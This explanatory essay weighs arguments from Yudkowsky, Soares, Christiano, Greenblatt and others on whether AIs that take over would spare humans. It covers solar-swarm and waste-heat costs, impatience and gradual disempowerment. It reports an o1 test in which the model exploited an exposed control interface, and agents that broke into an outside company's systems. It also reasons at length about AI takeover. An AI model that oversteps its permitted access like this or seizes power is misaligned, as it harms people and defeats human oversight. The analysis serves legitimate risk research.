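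Some economic arguments are more hopeful about human work. *AGI will not make labor worthless* predicts that people won't become economically obsolete as horses did, because they are imperfect substitutes for AIs and will own the wealth that AI creates. *What will remain for people to do* expects some paid work to remain even if machines are better at every task, partly because of comparative advantage and people's preferences. These arguments may hold while courts protect people's property, but after a takeover people would own only what the AIs let them keep. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, even the economics writer Noah Smith, who uses comparative advantage to argue that people will still have jobs, grants that competition with AIs for a scarce resource such as energy could change that.

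Grace argues in her post that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, not because ants have nothing to offer, as is commonly assumed. She says ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning places that people can't reach, if people could explain the jobs to them. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other, which is a good reason to doubt the ant analogy, but being able to talk doesn't make trade more profitable than taking. *Comparative advantage and AI* gives the example that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do it even if they could trade with them.

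Another objection, from a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, is that he never shows that killing people would be easier for an AI than trading with them. People would fight back, and an AI that attacked them would have to break whatever laws existed and might lose the trust of other AIs. In return, it would get atoms that it could easily find elsewhere. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to develop technology, such as molecular machines, that would make killing people very easy.

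Whether a takeover kills everyone depends largely on how complete it is. If many AIs still rely on shared laws, attacking humans could threaten the arrangements that protect the AIs from each other. If a few AIs hold all the power, humans can't resist much. Having several AIs in charge might not protect humans either, because the AIs could agree to divide the world among themselves and leave humans out. One commenter under Soares's post compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while they conquered other peoples.

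In their more recent statements, Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on these comparisons of costs. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of the supplement to their 2025 book, they argue mainly that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. In Spencer Greenberg's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares similarly compared people to ants that die under a skyscraper because the builders weren't thinking about them. He also illustrated his older point about replaceable trading partners with wolves, which people found useful but bred over time into dogs that suited them better.

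### Whether an AI would stop at enough

These arguments all assume that the AI always wants more. But many people stop working once they have enough money, and an AI might likewise be satisfied with a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the sunlight alone.

Yudkowsky's simplest answer is that if an AI escaped to the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer or solve hard engineering problems. He argues that a system can't do this without being tenacious, so training that rewards a model for solving harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious by default. In their book, as Lawfare quotes it, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mind that "is being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". Yudkowsky compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every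 pawn although it has no emotions. He says a version that let its opponent have a pawn or two when it was sure to win would be no simpler to build.

His example from 2024 was o1, an OpenAI model that newer systems have long since overtaken. OpenAI was testing whether o1 could break into computers, and a fault in the test kept one of the target programs from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that made the copy print the answer. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a much more serious case, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's systems.

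These cases show that AIs can go to great lengths to complete a task, but they are weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources. Stockfish tries to win every pawn until the game ends, but it doesn't try to play more games or get a faster computer. An AI could be just as relentless about a limited task and then stop. The cases do undermine the hope that AIs will be easygoing about their tasks, and a relentless AI might seize a lot of power to complete even a limited one.

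Yudkowsky also makes two technical arguments. One is that goals without limits are simpler than goals limited in space, time and effort, so training is more likely to produce them. The other is that an AI satisfied with a good-enough result might get it by building a second AI that has no such limit. This shows that a limited AI could build an unlimited one, but not that it would, because an AI that wanted only a modest result might have no reason to prefer this method over a safer one.

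In *Can the AI be satisfied*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many goals could always have a use for more resources if even one of those goals can never be fully satisfied. People want only a certain amount of oxygen, but they still want more wealth or a better world. An AI might get almost everything it wanted from a single power plant and still use the rest of the universe for its one remaining goal. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend more resources on making sure the car was red, and on defenses to keep anyone from ever painting it blue.

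Soares gave a similar answer when Greenberg noted that people sometimes decide they have enough of something. He said that people who have had enough of their careers usually want something else, such as more time with their families. He argued that many people seem unambitious only because nobody has offered them much power, and that they would still have wishes for a genie to grant. In his view, developers could build a lazy AI, but it wouldn't be profitable, and when chatbots have declined to do their work, companies have quickly trained them out of it.

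If training gives an AI a large, messy collection of goals, one of them could be a reluctance to harm existing people, so the argument from many goals also supports the other side. Christiano considered small preferences of this kind quite likely, but noted that an AI could also have small preferences against people. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires at least one goal that can always use more resources and no goal that protects humans. A messy collection makes the first condition more likely and the second less likely.

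AIs that want little are still a real possibility. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving such AIs what they want in some cases, mainly when the AI mostly wants to help and probably couldn't take over yet. It warns that this won't work indefinitely, and that there is still a high risk of such AIs taking control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity.

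An AI with limited wants could also kill people. If it wanted the resources of only a few solar systems, it would still start from Earth, and the most direct way to begin might make Earth uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it could reach its goal without killing anyone, but an AI that didn't care about people might not bother to spare them. For humans to survive, the AI would have to want so little that it never needed much of Earth.

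An AI that preferred to grow slowly would be less dangerous at first. The damage Christiano fears comes from building industry as fast as possible, so a patient AI might not wreck the climate in its early years. Some of its other reasons to clear Earth would also be weaker, because it would gain nothing from the few extra galaxies that a head start brings. But it could keep growing for a very long time and would eventually reach people's land and sunlight. Slow growth would save humanity only if the AI also stopped growing or gained some reason to spare people in the meantime.

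## The case that humans survive because sparing them is cheap

An AI that gives human survival no weight would clear Earth for even the smallest gain. Christiano and Greenblatt both accept something close to this, but think the gain is so small that almost any concern for people would outweigh it. In a 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would leave an AI with between a billionth and a trillionth more resources than sparing them. He argued that even a faint preference about humans would therefore matter more than the resources, whether the AI wanted people to live or to die.

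The argument compares c, the share of everything an AI could ever obtain that it would lose by sparing humans, with w, the share it would give up to keep them alive. The AI spares humans if w is larger than c. If sparing them took a tenth of everything, only an AI that cared about people a great deal would do it. If it took a billionth, an AI willing to give up a hundred-millionth would spare them, because it would accept a loss ten times as large. An indifferent AI has a w of zero and won't accept any loss, so Soares's narrower claim still holds.

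Christiano applied the same share to people, noting that a trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. Human societies spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and even on respecting gods that most of their members don't believe in. Where an AI might get a preference like this is a separate question from how many resources it would take to act on it.

### Sunlight for Earth

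Eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, about two parts in 10^15 of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would provide this power only if it preferred keeping humans alive to every other use of that power.

Growing food takes much more, because crops turn only about 0.1 to 1 percent of the sunlight on a field into something people can eat. Eight billion people therefore need 80 to 800 terawatts of light on their crops, compared with the roughly 20 terawatts that civilization now gets from fuels and power stations. Even 800 terawatts is only two parts in a trillion of the Sun's output. Keeping the planet as it is, with liquid oceans and working ecosystems, takes all the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about 170,000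 terawatts, or about 200 times the higher figure for crops.

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. By the time the light reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometers, and Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with a radius of 6,371 kilometers. Yudkowsky compared Earth's share with $77 of a billionaire's fortune.

An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose only that share if it could keep a gap between the Sun and Earth at all times. This is difficult because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. At Mercury's distance they complete an orbit in 88 days, so they would repeatedly pass between Earth and the Sun. The simplest solution is to leave a permanent band open around the whole sphere, in the plane of Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a single point of light, a band as wide as Earth's shadow would take up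 4.3 × 10^-5 of the sphere, or about one part in 23,000. That is 94,000 times as much as a gap that follows Earth.

Movable collectors could make up most of that difference. A collector in the band blocks Earth's light only while it is between Earth and the Sun, and the rest of the time it catches light that would have missed Earth anyway. It could turn edge-on as it passed and then turn back.

The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so a gap sized for a single point of light would show people on Earth only a tiny patch of it and leave the planet almost dark. A gap at Mercury's distance would need to be about 860,000 kilometers across to show them the whole Sun, and a fixed band of that width would take up 0.7 percent of the sphere. A collector in the plane of Earth's orbit would cross the gap in under seven hours, once every 116 days. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss Earth,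 but collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch it without shading Earth. The AI could therefore still keep its loss very close to 4.5 × 10^-10, but it would need a more elaborate swarm.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the collectors' own heat would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. If a complete swarm radiated its heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive almost as much infrared as it now gets in sunlight, in addition to the light through the gap. They conclude that preserving Earth is probably possible but would take effort.

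The loss of power, at least, is tiny. Suppose an AI had a project that needed a full year of the Sun's output. Leaving Earth its sunlight would delay the project by about a seventieth of a second if the gap followed Earth perfectly. If the AI left the wide band open and never caught the light that missed Earth, the delay would be less than three days.

### Heat comes before the swarm

Waste heat would endanger people long before solar collectors shaded Earth. Nearly all the energy that factories and computers use ends up as heat, and Earth can shed extra heat only by warming up and radiating more. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so adding 1 percent to the heat warms it by about 0.7°C, before feedbacks such as extra water vapor add to the warming.

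That 1 percent is 1,200 terawatts, about 60 times what civilization uses today. If an AI economy doubled its energy use every year, it would reach this level in about six years. Three to four years later, its heat would warm the planet by about 7°C. After another three or four years, industry would release as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the surface would be more than 50°C hotter than today, though most people would have died well before then.

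A swarm of solar collectors would have to cover 1 percent of the sphere around the Sun to dim Earth's sunlight by 1 percent. It would then collect about 3.8 × 10^24 watts, roughly three billion times the power that would warm Earth by 0.7°C. An economy's power use would have to double more than 30 times to grow from the lower level to the higher one. This supports Christiano's view that a wrecked climate is more likely to kill people than a swarm around the Sun.

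The same limit gives the AI its own reason to move into space early, since machines on Earth would overheat too. In orbit it could keep adding radiators. But its industry would start on Earth, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the oceans could cool its computers. Boiling them away would take about 4 × 10^27 joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in ten seconds, but Earth takes about a thousand years to absorb as much from sunlight. An AI would therefore need enormous power on Earth to boil the oceans quickly, and by the time it had that much, it could probably build in space.

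It is uncertain how long industry would stay mainly on Earth. Some forecasters expect swarms of solar collectors in space a few years after AIs automate AI research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) urges them to think harder about what building a swarm would take. If it takes decades, an AI that keeps expanding industry on Earth would have more time to overheat the planet, and one that wanted to protect people would have to limit that expansion for longer.

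### The price of waiting

An AI that wanted to keep people alive could limit the heat it produces, move its factories into space sooner than it otherwise would, or build shelters for people before letting the planet become uninhabitable. Each of these would slow it down, and the delay would permanently put some galaxies beyond its reach because, as Soares noted, distant galaxies keep becoming unreachable.

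Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how quickly this happens. Light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies currently up to 16.5 billion light years away, and this distance shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the distance, so the reachable volume shrinks at three times the percentage rate, or about one part in five billion a year. About three of the some 20 billion reachable galaxies become unreachable each year.

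No spacecraft could quite travel at the speed of light. Slower ones can reach far fewer galaxies, but a delay puts nearly the same proportion of them out of reach at any speed above about 2 percent of the speed of light. Ord's figures also depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, a delay may put fewer galaxies out of reach.

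Stars also burn fuel while an AI waits. The Sun has about five billion years of fuel left, so a year's delay wastes about one part in five billion of what remains. Most stars last much longer than the Sun, so the burned fuel at most roughly doubles the loss from a delay.

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, and that keeping people only as uploads would use about a trillionth. Ord's rate can be used to convert these fractions into delays. Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the comments, he adds that leaving Earth intact would cause a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one.

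| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | What it might pay for |
|---|---|---|
| About two days | One part in a trillion | Scanning people's brains, at Greenblatt's price for uploads |
| One month | One part in 60 billion | Moving people into shelters |
| One year | One part in 5 billion | Leaving Earth intact, if all goes fairly well |
| Three years | One part in 1.7 billion | Leaving Earth intact, at the top of Greenblatt's range |

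An AI would lose a billionth only after a delay of about five years, so Greenblatt's figures are consistent with Ord's. The lengths of the delays are much less certain than the loss per year, because they are guesses about how an AI would organize an industry that nobody has built. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month rather than a year. He thought the delay would be only hours or days on the view he associates with MIRI, in which AIs advance extremely quickly.

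A commenter on Redwood Research's notes doubted that sparing humans would delay the AI only briefly. The commenter thought the AI would face a major choice early on between using Earth's material for its first big projects and starting on the Moon and Mercury, which could take much longer. Greenblatt replied that the AI could build at full speed on Earth until it was able to make shelters. It could then move everyone into them, pausing in the meantime wherever its industry would otherwise kill people, and carry on afterwards. The commenter accepted that what matters is how long this early delay lasts and how much the AI minds it, and agreed that letting humans keep one star afterwards would be a small sacrifice for the AI.

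Sparing humans later would take almost nothing from the AI. Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, so a day's delay would lose the AI at least a hundred million times as much as leaving humans the Sun forever. Nearly all of the AI's sacrifice would come in the first months or years, while it is still building its industry on Earth.

Humans might not much like the form of survival that uses the fewest resources. An AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive might build them shelters on a planet whose oceans had boiled away, or it might scan everyone's brain. Scanning saves only a few weeks compared with shelters, so an AI that cared about what people wanted would have little reason to choose it. But an AI that cared only about having some record of humanity would have no reason to do more than scan.

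### When a small price is still too high

Sparing humans means giving up little only if the AI is patient. Suppose an AI values everything 1 percent less for each year it has to wait, as people do when they prefer money now to money later. Waiting a month would lose it about one part in 1,200 of everything it values, some 50 million times what a patient AI would lose from the galaxies it could no longer reach. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of what it values to spare humans would accept a month's delay only if its yearly discount were below about one part in 80 million, so almost any ordinary impatience would outweigh a preference that small.

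Greenblatt says his argument could fail if an AI is so impatient that it would lose more than a millionth of the value at stake from a month's delay. He adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over in the first place, because much of what they want would lose its value before the takeover was finished. They would also be more willing to accept a deal that gave them something right away. This lowers the risk from very impatient AIs but helps less with mildly impatient ones. An AI that discounted the future by 1 percent a year would still gain a great deal from a takeover that took two years.

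Even a patient AI might hurry if waiting was risky. If each month of delay added a one-in-a-million chance that humans or a rival AI would overthrow it, a month's delay would reduce what it could expect to gain by a millionth, which is 60,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. But haste can be risky too. Ord concludes in *The Precipice* that the relative loss each year is too small to justify a desperate rush into space. In his later paper he calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even one part in five billion. An AI might therefore gain more from expanding carefully than from expanding a month sooner, and it could protect people while it did so. This reasoning applies only once the AI is secure. While AIs are still fighting each other, a few days' lead could matter far more than the loss of distant galaxies.

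Sparing Earth would mean giving up a larger share of the resources an AI wants if it doesn't want distant galaxies. An AI that wanted only the matter in the solar system would give up about three parts in a million, because the Sun contains nearly all the mass. An AI that wanted only rock and metal from the four inner planets would give up about half of everything available, so it might need a much stronger reason to leave people where they are, even though its goals are modest.

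Another objection is that someone who cares slightly about something won't necessarily give up a slight share of their resources for it. A commenter under Redwood Research's notes gave the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. Such a person spends their whole fruit budget on peaches instead of putting 1 percent of it into apples. In the same way, an AI might mildly like having humans around and still choose more galaxies whenever the two conflict.

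By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or at least 17 billion stars. An AI that valued humanity as much as a thousand stars, and valued every additional star equally, would let everyone die to avoid the delay. But an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to spare humans would easily accept the delay, however much it acquired.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up about a billionth to a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning what those resources could achieve. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare people, because they would be using matter it could arrange better, but he thinks other kinds of motivation are plausible. He argued that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter thought that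 caring in terms of shares of one's resources might be peculiar to people and a poor model of an AI trained by rewards. The fact that sparing humans would take so few resources therefore helps only if the AI either respects the people already living on Earth or cares about them in proportion to its wealth.

Even then, the AI might never get around to sparing humans. Greenblatt points out that people and organizations are bad at acting on their tiniest priorities. A billionth of a $100,000 budget is a hundredth of a cent, and deciding how to spend it would cost more than that.

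An AI would be less likely to neglect a minor goal because even a tiny share of its resources would be so large. A trillionth of the reachable stars is at least a billion stars, easily enough to justify some thought about how to use them. Greenblatt also suggests that an AI running a huge industrial expansion would be better placed than a human organization to carry out small side projects, and he considers neglect plausible but unlikely. But neglect is somewhat more likely than the amount of resources suggests, because the AI would have to act on its small preference for humans during the busiest part of its expansion. If it waited, there might be no humans left to save.

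Finally, kindness could require more of an AI than giving up some sunlight and accepting a short delay. A commenter on LessWrong argued that even working out how much sunlight to spare might take more resources than the sunlight would provide. Supporting people would use resources continually, and the burden would be largest at the start, when the AI had the least. People would also complicate everything the AI planned, just as adding a second arm to a pendulum makes its simple motion chaotic. The commenter concluded that these burdens would outweigh a small amount of kindness.

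Sparing humans could take a large share of the AI's resources early on. Suppose its industry used 20 terawatts, about as much as civilization uses now, and it spent one kilowatt per person on care and supervision. Eight billion people would then take 40 percent of its power. If its economy doubled every year, that would delay its growth by about nine months, far more than the month that Greenblatt expects. A patient AI would still lose only about one part in seven billion of the resources it could eventually reach.

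The delay from more complicated planning is harder to estimate, but it would be small if the complications stayed near Earth. A 1 percent slowdown throughout a ten-year expansion would delay the AI by about five weeks. The objection would threaten the argument only if people on Earth kept slowing the AI's work in other galaxies, and an AI could avoid that by planning its distant projects as if people didn't exist. This objection is a good reason to expect that sparing people would delay the AI by more than a few days, but it doesn't show that the AI would lose much more than a billionth.

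## The case that humans end up comfortable but without influence

In most of the arguments so far, an AI wins power and its goals determine whether people survive. People could also lose their influence without any contest for power, and live well while they lost it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people push for what they want by voting, shopping and protesting, and partly because these systems need people's work, taxes and participation to run. If AI replaces the work, people can still vote and shop, but these systems no longer depend on them.

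Gradual disempowerment requires only that companies, agencies and individuals keep finding that an AI does some job better or more cheaply than a person, even if no AI plots against anyone. Much of the process falls outside Greenblatt's narrow definition of a takeover but fits Christiano's looser one.

### How people lose their hold

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the economic part of this case with Hammer Co., an imaginary manufacturer that can buy robots to make its hammers and AI agents to run its offices. The owner may like the staff, but once a rival automates, keeping them means charging more for hammers. When the staff lose their wages, they also lose much of their influence over what the economy produces, because companies make what people with money will buy.

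Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live better than anyone does today. In the absolute kind, they can no longer secure what they need to live.

Governments also depend on people. They tax wages, and they need officials to carry out policy and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource and often gives its citizens little say because it doesn't need their taxes. The Gulf monarchies, for example, pay their citizens generously and allow them little political power. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that labor-replacing AI gives societies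 less reason to care about people and makes existing powers harder to dislodge. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that this can happen without malice, because institutions that see human judgment as slow and expensive will remove it.

Culture is the least obvious case. Until now, beliefs that stopped people from working or staying alive tended to die out, because the groups that held them fell behind. If machines did all the work, that limit would disappear. Tom Davidson accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed published criticism of the argument. AIs would also produce most of the news, entertainment and companionship, so they could change what people want as well as how people get it.

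*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some data on the earliest steps toward this outcome. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that they could distort users' view of reality or lead users to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to do this, but users rated the more worrying conversations more highly. This is weak evidence about whole societies, since letting a chatbot write a text to a friend is very different from losing control of a government. The proposed link between the two is competition. Teams of people and AIs might outperform people working alone even if the teams' output drifted away from what people value, and important work would then drift with it.

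Two formal models describe such a drift. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe to one person who relies on an AI's advice. AIs that only answer questions have long been proposed as a safe design, but such an AI's influence can grow if its answers affect how much the person relies on it later. The other model, by Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of the research institute RAND, covers groups that make decisions. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux describes three ways such groups can lose control. They can automate people out of a decision, let AIs become members, or let an AI choose which options people see. He thinks the last would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI left out.

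Kulveit and colleagues also argue that when humans lose influence in one area, they lose it faster in the others. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from a few automated companies. It then has a reason to relax rules those companies dislike. Under looser rules, the companies replace more workers and spend part of the savings on AI-written campaigns that make further automation seem natural. Voters who want to protect their incomes then have to persuade a public that hears mostly from those campaigns.

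Davidson asked why the feedback couldn't keep things good, since people start with the wealth, the votes and the attention, and each of these could protect the others. A defender of the paper answered that the feedback could easily run the other way. If both are possible, a lot depends on whether people's economic power starts to slip.

### A smaller share with nobody poorer

Suppose people receive all the income in an economy today, and their income then stays the same while AI-run companies make the whole economy grow by 30 percent a year. After n years, people receive 1/1.3^n of the total, which is 77 percent after one year, 27 percent after five and 7 percent after ten. After 20 years the economy is 190 times as large, and people receive about half a percent of its income, though nobody is poorer.

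Raising human income makes little difference. If it grew by 5 percent a year, people would be 2.7 times as rich after 20 years but would still receive only 1.4 percent of the total.

A steady income buys a steady standard of living only if prices hold. AIs could make most goods cheaper, but they couldn't easily make more land on Earth. Suppose a household with a steady income spends 5 percent of it renting the land under its home and the fields that feed it, and rents rise as fast as the economy. Within 12 years the rent would take its entire income. A household that owned the same land would become very rich. So even if nobody steals anything, how people fare depends on what they own when their wages stop.

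### Who would own the machines

Davidson disputes the income example's assumption that the growth goes to someone other than people. People would lose their wages but would still own the factories and computers, so by default the income from these would go to humans. Even if AIs earned wages, competition might push those wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax the rest. He expects power to end up with a few wealthy people and officials. He guesses that all humans losing power even after developers solve alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

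But owners would have to reinvest most of their income to keep their share. Suppose capital earns 35 percent a year while the economy grows by 30 percent. An owner who reinvests six-sevenths of this income keeps pace. An owner who spends half gets richer by 17.5 percent a year. After 20 years, the second owner has 25 times as much wealth as before but only 13 percent of the original share. Even very rich people could thus lose most of their influence to AIs or other people who spent less.

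Most people own too little to have this choice. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell considers a world where machines can do all work, so the share of income going to owners of capital rises from its historical 20 to 40 percent to nearly 100 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent own no stocks. The Gini coefficient for American incomes before taxes and benefits is 0.42 today, on a scale from 0, where everyone receives the same, to 1, where one person receives everything. Trammell suggests that it could settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest value on record for any country is 0.63. Ordinary savers also can't easily invest in private companies, where much of the new AI wealth is. This supports Davidson's view that humans would keep the wealth, but most people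 would own little of it.

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge doubts that even owners of capital would keep up. Landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and many of the people who built it started with one small business and kept reinvesting the profits. Aristocrats could have kept up by buying a share of every new company, but that is hard to do during rapid change. Modern index funds have the same weakness because they mostly hold companies that are already large.

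A commenter objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that these heirs are a tiny remnant of the class that once lived on land rents, and estimated that this class made up at least 1 percent of Europe's population in the 18th century. For the families that kept their estates, the history looks a lot like comfortable disempowerment.

Ownership may also stop giving people control. In reply to Davidson, Kulveit pointed out that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, though the King has almost no say in how it is spent. He expects AIs in government to serve the institution rather than the officials who nominally lead it. Another commenter thought the example supported the opposite conclusion, because English kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the commenter thought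 the closest parallel would be a violent takeover by AIs in some countries, followed by surrender in others.

Davidson, like Shulman in his reply to Critch, expects leaders with honest AI advisers to stop the process in time. A defender of the paper suggested that many leaders might accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AIs do as they please. Each leader who took such a deal would press the others to take one too. This failure is plausible among rivals, but less so if only two governments and a few companies have to agree.

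### Whether law would protect the owners

People who own enough to live on still need AIs to respect their property. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that AIs' respect for law matters more than their values. He compared humans living among far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to, who would care less about its people's opinions than about whether they rob retirees. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, people's savings could buy them "a comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that modest savings and secure property could support many descendants, because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence.

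*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts with the same comparison as the solar panel example, in which an AI gained more by taking a person's land than by buying their labor. Hanson's argument depends on the seizure also damaging the law that protects AIs from each other. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi imagines AIs reasoning that whoever robs humans first might rob them next. On AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he said that humans wouldn't have to work at all, because AIs would avoid seizures that might disrupt capital markets in general.

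In the income example, AIs that took everything people received after 20 years would gain half a percent of the total. Suppose the seizure added a 1 percent chance of a conflict among the AIs that destroyed half of everything they had. The expected loss would also be about half a percent, so the AIs would gain nothing on average. The gain from a seizure shrinks as people's share does, so people might be safer from one as their share fell.

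AIs with limited power have a similar reason to prefer compromise to conquest. If an AI expects to acquire 90 percent of everything legally but would lose it all in a failed attempt to seize power, it should make the attempt only if it is more than 90 percent sure of succeeding. This is a good reason to expect peace while no AI or group of AIs is dominant. But an AI could obey the law until it was almost certain to win, and a group of AIs could agree to protect each other's property without protecting people's.

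In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that under today's law humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict would hurt both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that the two sides could build trust through many small trades.

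Davidson expects humans to keep their share of income partly because he sees no competitive pressure for AIs to own capital. Giving AIs property makes them less likely to attack, but it also makes it easier for them to end up owning nearly everything.

Governments can also take property lawfully. In the decades around 1800, the English Parliament enclosed large areas of common land and ended rights that poor villagers had relied on for generations, while landowners' property stayed secure. A legislature that depended on AIs could tax all land at a rate that data centers could afford and families could not, and the families would have to leave. Pensions are a more hopeful comparison. Societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be old one day. AIs don't expect to become human, but an AI that expected newer models to overtake it might want laws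 that protect anyone who has been overtaken, which could include humans.

### Whether the comfort would last

A defender of the paper argued that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens because they needed them. After full automation, people's comfort would have to rest on the law, on the goodwill of whoever held power, or on people using so few resources that nobody bothered to take them. Davidson thinks it would be very cheap to keep everyone alive if people limited how many children they had. The defender agreed that wealthy owners could afford it, but thought at least one of the many ideologies that favor replacing humans would appeal to them more. The owners might, for example, make everyone upload their minds to save money.

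Some people find peaceful disempowerment acceptable. A commenter under Millidge's post argued that AIs could deserve control of the future as much as human children do, and that many aristocrats benefited from the industrial society that ended their class's rule. Another commenter asked whether the AIs would show people the same concern in return. How long people stayed comfortable would depend on the answer, and those who welcomed AIs as their successors might not insist on safeguards before finding out.

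People who changed their minds would find it hard to regain power. Strikes and tax revolts work only if someone needs people's work or money, and Christiano's 100 billion AI employees could easily keep people from taking their jobs back. The best chance is to act early. In the income example, if a government took ten years to agree on a remedy, people would by then receive only a fourteenth of all income. Davidson argues that a gradual loss is less urgent to work on now than a sudden takeover, because it gives people time to understand what is happening and to use AI to help fix it. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide a range of decisions AIs make. Kulveit and colleagues also want better measures of human influence, along with limits on AI autonomy and taxes on AI revenue.

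*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose control. If a war or failing institutions stopped that progress before machines could do everything, companies and governments would need people again, and people would regain some bargaining power. An interruption after full automation would help people much less, unless it also broke the machines.

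Gradual disempowerment could also end in extinction without anyone intending it. Suppose energy use grew as fast as the economy in the income example, starting from today's 20 terawatts, and industry stayed on Earth. Waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.7°C after 16 years, about 2°C after 20 and more than 20°C after 30, not counting climate feedbacks. Energy use may grow more slowly than income, and industry could move into space. But machines could probably tolerate temperatures that would kill people, so someone would have to insist on one or the other in time.

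Kulveit and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could end in extinction. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi writes that he thinks people are unlikely to survive it for long and that he knows of no good solution. Davidson finds extinction harder to believe, because people would see their deaths coming and try hard to coordinate. In the most convincing version he could construct, people stay alive while AIs that don't seek power use more than 99 percent of all resources for things no human values. Leaders do little about it because their own lives aren't at risk.

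Davidson's reasoning is a good argument against early deaths but a weaker one against later deaths, because people who ignored their loss of influence while they were safe might have too little left to protect themselves once they were in danger.

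## Whether an AI with alien values would care about humans at all

Keeping people alive after a takeover would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually obtain, but an AI would give up even that much only if it cared about people at least slightly. In 2023, Christiano and Soares argued about how likely an AI is to care that much in the comments under one of Soares's posts, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, joined in. Christiano thought a takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people and that humanity should try hard to avoid one. But he objected to how confidently Soares and Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would care too little about people to let any live.

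### The one smart mind anyone has seen

Christiano used "kindness" to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping existing weaker agents get what they want. He thinks people care a little about actual cows and what those cows want, whereas someone who only enjoyed looking at cows might replace them with prettier ones. Soares called this trait "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word had too many other associations.

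Christiano thought it safe to say that humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting whatever weak creatures happen to exist. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. If so, they were nearly certain that AIs would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only example so far of a highly intelligent mind.

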